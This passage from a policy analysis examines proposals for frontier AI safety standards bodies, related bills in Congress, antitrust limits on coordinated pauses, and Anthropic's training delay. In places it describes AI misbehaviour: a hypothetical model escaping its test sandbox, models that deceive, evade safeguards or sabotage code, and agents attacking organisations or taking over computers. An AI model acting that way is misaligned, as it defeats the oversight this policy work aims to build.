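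Publishing the experts' employers and the minutes would take little effort and answer much of the criticism. Some experts might speak less freely if their names appeared beside their arguments. That is a good reason for confidentiality when safety researchers are discussing an unfinished result, but a weak one when people are writing rules with legal effect.

### Do standards settle for too little?

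Voting rules favour texts that few countries strongly oppose. In an ISO ballot with 40 votes, 11 negative ones are enough to stop a draft. If 11 countries think mandatory outside testing would burden their companies, the committee has to soften the requirement or abandon the standard. It may well soften the requirement before the ballot, in which case no recorded vote would show what the objectors removed. ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with this kind of softening, because it requires organisations to manage their risks but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. That could also reflect its purpose, since no single limit would suit both a frontier lab and a hospital's scheduling program.

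Any agreement that needs the consent of the companies it restricts will tend towards what the most reluctant one accepts. Informal arrangements are no exception. Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is optional, and the White House accord's controls are loosely defined. Formal standards have the same problem and also take years to agree.

The advantage of formal standards is that a weak one with legal effect can be strengthened. A regulator can refuse to recognise it, and in Europe a national government or the European Parliament can object even after publication. A committee can also revise the standard after an accident shows what was missing. The EU's code reached the labs faster because it did not have to go through the formal standards process. When European standards for general-purpose models are eventually written, the code's safety chapter will give the drafters a minimum to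 start from, but the labs' experts will have another chance to argue for weaker requirements.

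## The plan for an industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation to write safety standards for the most capable AI models. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up such a body under federal supervision. By late September, the three labs intended to go ahead without the government. Their body would depend mostly on its members' consent, whereas a federally supervised one could eventually keep an unsafe model off the American market.

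### What Hassabis proposed

On 14 July, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he stopped running Google's AI work in August, remains DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy.

The standards body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class", and raise them as AI improved. Developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement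 could apply to foreign and open-weight models too, but not to less capable models from startups or universities.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months, far more often than ISO could revise a standard. Labs would help design the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that no lab could train its model on the questions. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

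In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent board members and wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. He called the government's intervention over Claude Fable 5 in June "a bit of a wake-up call". The government had used an export-control order, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating with no established procedure. Even a lab that dislikes regulation might prefer a predictable test to that kind of negotiation.

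### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It also licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join, and members' fees fund FINRA's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

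Suppose a brokerage firm sells risky investments to retired customers and hides the fees. FINRA can inspect the firm's records and then fine it or order it to repay the customers. If the firm refuses, FINRA can expel it, which ends its business with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC, but it cannot resign from FINRA and keep selling to the public.

Hassabis kept FINRA's industry funding and federal oversight. He also kept its power to shut a company out of the market, though only at the later, compulsory stage, and he did not propose fines. The proposed body would have a harder job than FINRA's examiners in one respect, because it would have to use tests to predict how a model will behave once millions of people are using it, while examiners can check a broker's records of what the firm has already done.

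FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Suppose proper supervision costs a firm $20 million a year, and neglecting it brings a $5 million fine every second year. The fines average $2.5 million a year, so the firm saves $17.5 million a year by breaking the rules.

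FINRA has also been slow to use its powers. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it may be inclined to find fault, but FINRA's total of zero is low even if SLCG counted too many.

### Amodei's and Altman's alternatives

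Amodei and Altman published their own plans within about five weeks of Hassabis's essay. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to lead. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, notes that outside testing would break with the industry's habit of reporting on its own models. The three disagreed about who should have the final say.

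Amodei's proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in them. A similar agency for AI could block dangerous models as soon as it began work. But AI tests are much less mature than aircraft tests, so the agency might block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Hassabis's voluntary stage would allow time to find out whether the tests work, but labs could keep arguing that the tests aren't ready. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who directs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn's readers, in effect, that he would accept a voluntary start only with "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

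Altman bases his proposed US-led forum on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The forum would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. That pressure would work poorly on a country with strong models of its own. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to Kahn, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

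Under Hassabis's plan, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests, and other countries might come to rely on the results, as many already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But Kahn points out that a government that built a model for its own military would have no American sales to lose.

### How the labs came to plan a private body

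At first, federal oversight looked possible. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the SEC would have overseen the new body. The SEC already supervises self-regulatory organisations, but its authority concerns securities, so Congress might have had to extend that authority to AI.

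Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set up a working group. By mid-September it had met several times since July, most recently the previous week, according to *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's etnet. The Information first reported the private talks on 13 September.

On 24 September, The Information reported that the labs would proceed with a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had originally wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify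 outside auditors.

The labs had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bangladeshi summary of The Information's story. That decision would largely determine the authority's size. The Frontier Model Forum, which writes guidance, operates on a few million dollars a year. Testing unreleased models would require far more computing power, as well as engineers the labs would want to hire themselves.

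People involved in the plan doubted that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the money or technical capacity to test the most advanced models. They have an interest in making a private body look necessary, but the center's leadership was unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

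### Where the plan stands

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the authority had launched. Prothom Alo reports that the labs had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as possible chief executives. Neither appointment has become public, nor have any founding documents, a budget or a list of members beyond the three labs. The table compares the labs' reported plan with FINRA and with Hassabis's proposal.

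| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The labs' reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Most firms that trade securities for the public | Frontier labs, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of US sales | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who pays | Members | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| What it checks | Conduct of brokers and firms | Models before release | Not settled; it may only write standards and certify auditors |
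| Strongest penalty | Expulsion from the business | Exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
| Government overseer | SEC | Federal government | None |

The last two rows show how far the plan has moved from its model, FINRA. FINRA's members obey it largely because the law makes membership a condition of doing business, and the SEC can intervene if FINRA fails. A private authority could copy FINRA's committees and rulebook without gaining either advantage.

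### What happens when a model fails

Suppose lab A submits a model 30 days before its planned release, and the model breaks out of its test environment in six of 200 trials (3%). The authority's staff read the records of all six escapes to rule out mistakes in the test, like those that made Claude look worse than it was in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The escapes are real, so lab A changes the model and resubmits it. The changed model doesn't escape in any of 200 trials.

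That result makes it very unlikely that A changed nothing. If the model still escaped 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no escapes would be 0.2% (0.97^200). But if A had merely reduced the rate to 1%, the chance would be 13%. With 500 trials, that chance would fall to 0.7%. More testing therefore gives a much better answer, if the model does not recognise the test. But it takes time, and A wants to release on schedule.

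With government backing and a compulsory test, the authority could require the extra trials. A could not legally sell the model in the United States until the model passed, and its rivals would face the same test, so A would not lose customers to a lab that had skipped it. A could appeal to the overseeing agency if it thought the test was unfair. By the earlier arithmetic, if A would lose its whole payoff by failing, a test that caught a little over half of the dangerous models would make being careful the better choice, even against a rival that rushed.

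Without government backing, A could ignore the authority's advice and release the model. The authority could refuse to certify the model and, if A had agreed to this when it joined, publish the failure. Expelling A would be counterproductive because it would free A from further tests and, if the three founders shared the costs equally, remove a third of the authority's budget. FINRA can more easily afford to lose a member because it has thousands.

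A private authority could gain some power through contracts. For example, each member could pay a deposit that it would lose if it released a model that had failed. If A would lose $200 million in profit from a four-week delay, a deposit of $50 million would not stop it from releasing the model, but one of $250 million could. Labs are most likely to accept such terms before they know whose model will fail. A joint penalty on one member would still have to comply with competition law.

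Existing laws might help too. If A's published safety framework promised that it would not release a model that failed the authority's test, breaking that promise could have legal consequences in California. The record of the failure could also have legal consequences if the model later hurt someone. Customers could add pressure by buying only certified models, although this would work better with banks and government departments than with people choosing a chatbot.

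### Who writes the rules?

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the leading labs of forming a cartel, agrees that AI needs guardrails. In a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Consistent with this, Cohere later signed the Paris declaration's promise to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google did not.

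Smaller companies have good reason to care who writes the rules, because the same compliance cost takes up a larger share of their sales. Suppose the tests and paperwork cost $20 million per model. That is 0.1% of yearly sales for a lab with $20 billion in sales, but 10% for a competitor with $200 million. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process.

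This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary highly critical of the labs, argues that the White House accord serves the same purpose. If Congress turns the accord into law, the signatories will have written rules that they already follow, and their competitors will have to pay to catch up. This overstates the signatories' compliance, since three of the six had not announced auditors when asked in October, but the signatories do have an incentive to write rules that favor them. AI Central adds that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the labs' safety campaign as a "moat" that keeps competitors out.

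Critics of FINRA have the opposite worry, that an industry-funded regulator will be too soft. A captured body could be both too demanding and too soft. It might require 400 pages of documents for each model, which a large lab can easily produce, while setting a hacking test that hardly any model fails. This would place a heavy burden on newcomers and make the public no safer. Outsiders judging the authority should therefore look at how many models fail its tests and what happens to them, as well as the length of its rulebook.

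Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the idea and advised President Trump against it in a phone call over the summer, according to Scripps News, citing Politico. His reasons are not public. Meta releases some models as open weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them, so a test before release would matter more for Meta than for a lab that can switch its model off. Without Meta and Musk's company, the authority would cover only some of the leading American AI labs.

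Some critics of regulation did not share Zuckerberg's view. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said in July that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, Kahn reports. Musk called the idea "a good starting point for discussions". Both were responding to the July proposal, so their comments do not show that they support the authority that the three labs planned in September.

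### How the labs answer these objections

Hassabis had anticipated part of Gomez's objection in his essay, which proposes giving open-source developers a place on the board, exempting models below the frontier and letting any organisation qualify by building a good enough model. He told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". The exemption would help many startups, but a company would lose it when its models reached the frontier and it began to threaten the leaders.

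These answers are also less convincing for the private authority, because the labs have not announced a board with an independent majority and no agency could overrule the founders if they favoured themselves. The labs could partly answer Gomez by letting Cohere and open-weight developers help write the first standards, before the important decisions are made.

The labs can also defend acting without the government. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to etnet, and the labs can reasonably say they asked for supervision and did not get it. A private body could start testing while politicians argue, and its results might persuade Congress that compulsory tests are practical. But like the White House accord, it could give legislators a reason to wait.

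### The bills in Congress

A federal law could supply the legal force that a private authority lacks. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced with Democratic support on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties would depend on its size.

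The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's summary, counted 11 co-sponsors in mid-November. In the hypothetical case above, an auditor could report that lab A's model kept escaping, but the Secretary could stop the release only by finding that the danger was both imminent and catastrophic. A 3% escape rate in a test might not meet that standard. Stopping a release would be much harder under the bill than under Hassabis's requirement that every frontier model pass a test.

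By 1 December, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. For example, if California required faster incident reports than the federal law did, it could keep its deadline.

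Several other proposals would give the government a more direct role in testing. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and will join the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

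None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

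## Agreements to slow development, and what competition law allows

A law that made every lab pass the same tests would remove the advantage of skipping them, but Congress has not passed one. The labs could instead agree to slow down. US competition law makes that risky, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be illegal whatever its purpose. By early December 2026, no two labs were known to have made such an agreement. Some companies had slowed down on their own, most recently Anthropic, which delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

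### How the law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are so likely to hurt customers that courts condemn them without considering any justification. These are illegal "per se", meaning in themselves.

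*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a pause could count as a limit on output. If two labs each planned to release a better, cheaper model in March but agreed to wait until September, their customers would pay more for worse products for six months. Cement makers harm builders in much the same way when they agree to close some of their kilns. The labs would have a better motive, but in a per se case the court would not consider it.

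Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act rests on the judgement that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them.

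Losing such a case would be expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a pause cost customers $1 billion, the labs would owe $3 billion. A 5% chance of that outcome is an expected cost of $150 million, before legal fees. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal agencies decide not to. The European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, so permission from the US government would not make an agreement legal there.

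### Four acts, from sharing a flaw to agreeing to pause

The table lists four kinds of cooperation in order of legal risk. The order follows from Felstead's and Mondaq's analyses, but how the law treats any real agreement would depend on its details.

| What the labs do | What each lab can still decide alone | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Share a flaw | Everything about its products | Low risk if the information is technical |
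| Adopt a common test | Whether to release a model that does badly | Rule of reason |
| Agree on a release threshold | Little, if the threshold is binding | Uncertain, and possibly illegal per se |
| Agree to pause | Nothing about the paused work | Highest risk of being illegal per se |

Sharing information about flaws has the best legal protection. Besides the 2014 policy statement described earlier, a 2015 cybersecurity law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange signs of cyber threats or defenses against them. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this law already covers some research that labs might share. It would seem to cover a jailbreak that helps hackers, but evidence that a model lies to its users fits less well. Felstead recommends an explicit exemption for AI to remove the doubt.

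A test shared by the labs leaves each one free to decide what to release, but it can still harm competition if it keeps smaller companies out of the market. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The labs would face less legal risk if they published the test, let any developer use it and did not require anyone to pass.

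Whether a release threshold limits output depends on its wording. If three labs agree that a model which completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks counts as dangerous, they have adopted a shared definition, but if they also promise not to release such a model, they have limited output. Many safety proposals depend on that promise, because a definition alone does not stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model.

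Of the remedies discussed at the start, competition law gives labs the most freedom to exchange information, which can build enough trust for them to cooperate in a Stag Hunt. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma they need binding promises and penalties, and courts are most likely to condemn agreements that include these.

### The 2023 plan for coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the other labs, which would stop work on similar models. The labs would then investigate the danger, find ways to reduce it, and resume once they met safety thresholds they had set in advance.

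Suppose lab A discovers that its half-trained model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. It stops training and tells B and C, whose models use a similar method. B and C stop too, so A does not fall behind by reporting what it found. After eight weeks the labs have filters that experts cannot get past, and all three resume training.

The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes the labs stop.

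In the voluntary version, each lab decides for itself whether to slow down, under pressure from the public. Felstead sees little legal risk because the labs make no agreement with each other. But public pressure may not be strong enough. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in large training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

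In the second version, the labs sign an agreement to pause when a model fails. This gives each lab a reason to expect the others to stop, but it is also the version most likely to be illegal per se. A plaintiff could use the signed commitment to show that the labs agreed, the notices to show how they carried the agreement out, and a penalty for leaving to show that they meant it to be binding. Better detection and larger penalties would make the agreement more effective by raising q and F in the earlier arithmetic, but they would also strengthen the case against the labs.

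The third version uses a shared auditor. Each lab signs its own contract with the auditor, which runs the tests and decides when to trigger a pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, since the labs make no promises directly to one another. But when A's model fails, B must stop work too, so a court could still treat the separate contracts as one agreement between rivals. The legal risk would be smaller if the auditor could stop only the lab whose model had failed, but B could then overtake A, which the scheme was meant to prevent.

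In the fourth version, the law requires labs to test their models and to stop when they find a dangerous capability. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The main weakness of this version is that no such law exists. Legislators would also have to decide which results trigger a pause and who can end it, and a US law would not stop a lab that neither operates nor sells in the country.

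The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to suspend their systems or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would make stopping technically easier. No pause can work without such a mechanism, but having one does not settle when to use it.

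### Remedies short of a new safety law

Congress has already reduced the legal risk of some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and a company that loses pays only the actual damages. In the example above, the labs would owe $1 billion instead of $3 billion. Felstead thinks well-designed safety collaborations could qualify, since the law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research.

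The act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help labs that develop a test together but not labs that agree to pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, as long as they are temporary, public and open to review. A general promise to develop AI more slowly would not qualify, but labs might, for instance, be allowed to stop work for 60 days after a model showed a new ability to attack power grids. They would need an official's approval to pause for longer.

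The federal agencies could also act without Congress. The Department of Justice and the FTC used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described arrangements unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI labs.

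In the meantime, a lab can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review", in which the department explains how it would apply the law to the plan. A review can take months, so it suits a planned testing programme better than an emergency such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

Guidance has limits that an exemption would not. Mondaq points out that it governs only how the agencies use their own discretion, although courts may find it persuasive when a customer or a state sues. The agencies can also withdraw it. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce considers this an advantage, because guidance can stop being useful. A lab about to sign a two-year agreement might see it as a drawback, since the agencies withdrew their previous guidance.

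### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wants more protection than guidance would give. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the request as narrow, but the industry may have asked for more in private. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

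Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the labs did not need a waiver for their safety talks. His statement is compatible with Amodei's because they concern different activities. Talks about testing methods or a future standards body carry little legal risk if the companies avoid commercial subjects, but joint limits on pace would restrict output. If the private talks moved on to such limits, Lehane's assurance would no longer apply.

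Current and former antitrust officials mostly oppose an exemption. Ferguson said combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading labs from competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, her former counterpart at the Justice Department, said companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the department's antitrust division, also thinks the existing rules are adequate, but offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern.

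These officials have a strong case on information sharing and common tests, but a weaker one on a pause, since a lab that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. A lab's lawyers also can't rely much on Kanter's assurance, because he no longer decides which cases the government brings and never controlled private lawsuits. Felstead worries that fear of years in court can deter even cooperation that a court would eventually approve.

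The experts consulted by the Chamber, a business lobby group, took positions between those of Amodei and the officials. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against competition, because that could lead them to consider many other social and political goals too. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without clear rules would be a "slippery slope".

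Despite this opposition, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed it. It is not known whether the exemption survived. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version of the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate was stalled on its version. Lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to the final text on 1 December, when Lau and colleagues published their monthly review, and the public argument was about exports of AI chips to China.

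The FTC is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over consumer protection, but nothing public so far connects that investigation to coordination between the companies. The public inquiry into collaboration guidelines does concern coordination, but its purpose is to write guidance rather than investigate a company.

### The calls for a slowdown

In a June 2026 essay quoted by Felstead, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company would slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The institute said a credible pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country, and rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

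The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Its signatories came from competing companies, but they signed as individuals and could not commit their employers to anything.

Amodei's essay of 12 September gave two reasons to slow down: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and AI agents had attacked outside organisations that summer. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents with similar motives but greater abilities could take over computers across the internet, though this was a personal judgement rather than a test result. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense. He explained that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He now thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

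Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

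That support did not come. The heads of the rival labs endorsed versions of the plan within hours, but on 14 September President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The labs' leaders had agreed in public that the industry should slow down, but they had not agreed on how much, and they had no legal protection for making such an agreement.

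### How far the evaluator pledges have gone

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Evaluators inside a lab would make a promise to slow down much easier to check. A lab could claim to have stopped training a model while continuing under another project name. An outsider who tests only released models would not find out for months, but an evaluator who could see which jobs were running on the lab's computers might notice the same day. In the repeated game described at the start, restraint depends on detection this quick.

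Anthropic has started to keep its pledge. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This finding bears directly on Amodei's first reason for slowing down and is more useful coming from METR than from Anthropic.

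OpenAI made a similar pledge after Anthropic did. Its November agreement with four outside organisations partly fulfils the pledge by giving them access to models and code, but that is not the same as working inside the company every day.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both pledges but argues that neither lab has provided the full employee-like access it promised. He thinks the labs are reluctant because protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and inconvenient. The labs could reasonably keep some secrets from evaluators, especially those who also work with a competitor, but readers of an evaluator's report need to know what the lab withheld. A report that found no hidden training runs would be weak evidence if the evaluator could see only half of the lab's computers.

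The pledges raise few problems under competition law, because each lab chose its own evaluators and can act on their findings without the other labs. That would change if one lab's evaluator could make other labs stop work, as the shared auditor can in the third version of coordinated pausing.

### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

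The company said it was using the time to move more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also said it had set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. Moving senior engineers away from building the next model is better evidence of a real sacrifice.

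Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. He put the lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of it. Companies in a Prisoner's Dilemma would not be expected to make this kind of sacrifice, and this one came from Anthropic nine months after it dropped its general pledge to pause. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that training would otherwise have begun in November, although an embedded evaluator could check the company's plans.

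As a second step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own waiting period.

Waiting 14 days to use a new model slows progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by a little over two days. On the same assumption, a 60-day wait would delay it by ten days and a 90-day wait by 15. The time to examine the model may be worth more than the slowdown. If two weeks is long enough to discover that a model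 sabotages code, researchers can keep it from working on its successor.

IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited its own use of another while testing continued.

Amodei still rejected a full stop, calling a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. His position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would probably pause if its rivals verifiably did. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant developer, including those in China. The answer would show whether he objects to pausing itself or only to pausing while others continue.

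The same essay proposed legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and broader limits on the pace of development. Under this legislation, regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. The proposal resembles the fourth version of coordinated pausing, and it would let labs slow down together without making an agreement that a court could punish them for.

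### Which steps the labs took together

None of the slowdowns was joint, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Amodei's rivals replied to his essay in public, each speaking for their own company. Anthropic and OpenAI made separate promises about evaluators. Anthropic decided on the training delay and the 14-day wait by itself, and made neither conditional on what other labs did. The White House accord and the planned standards body are joint projects, but neither commits a lab to slow down.

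The labs kept introducing new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's first essay, and by December Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean an end to training or technical progress, so these releases did not break a promise. But without an agreed rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are moving more slowly than they otherwise would.

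The legality of two labs doing the same thing depends heavily on whether they agreed to do it. If OpenAI read Amodei's essay and adopted its own 14-day wait a week later, the Sherman Act would not prohibit that parallel decision. If the two chief executives had first agreed by phone to wait, the same 14 days could be an illegal limit on output. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, such as private meetings shortly before rivals change course together. The labs' informal talks could therefore make a later slowdown harder to defend, even if nobody mentioned one. Written agendas and minutes would help the companies prove what they discussed, but would also make the talks somewhat less candid and therefore less useful.

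## What the channels did during the agent incidents of 2026

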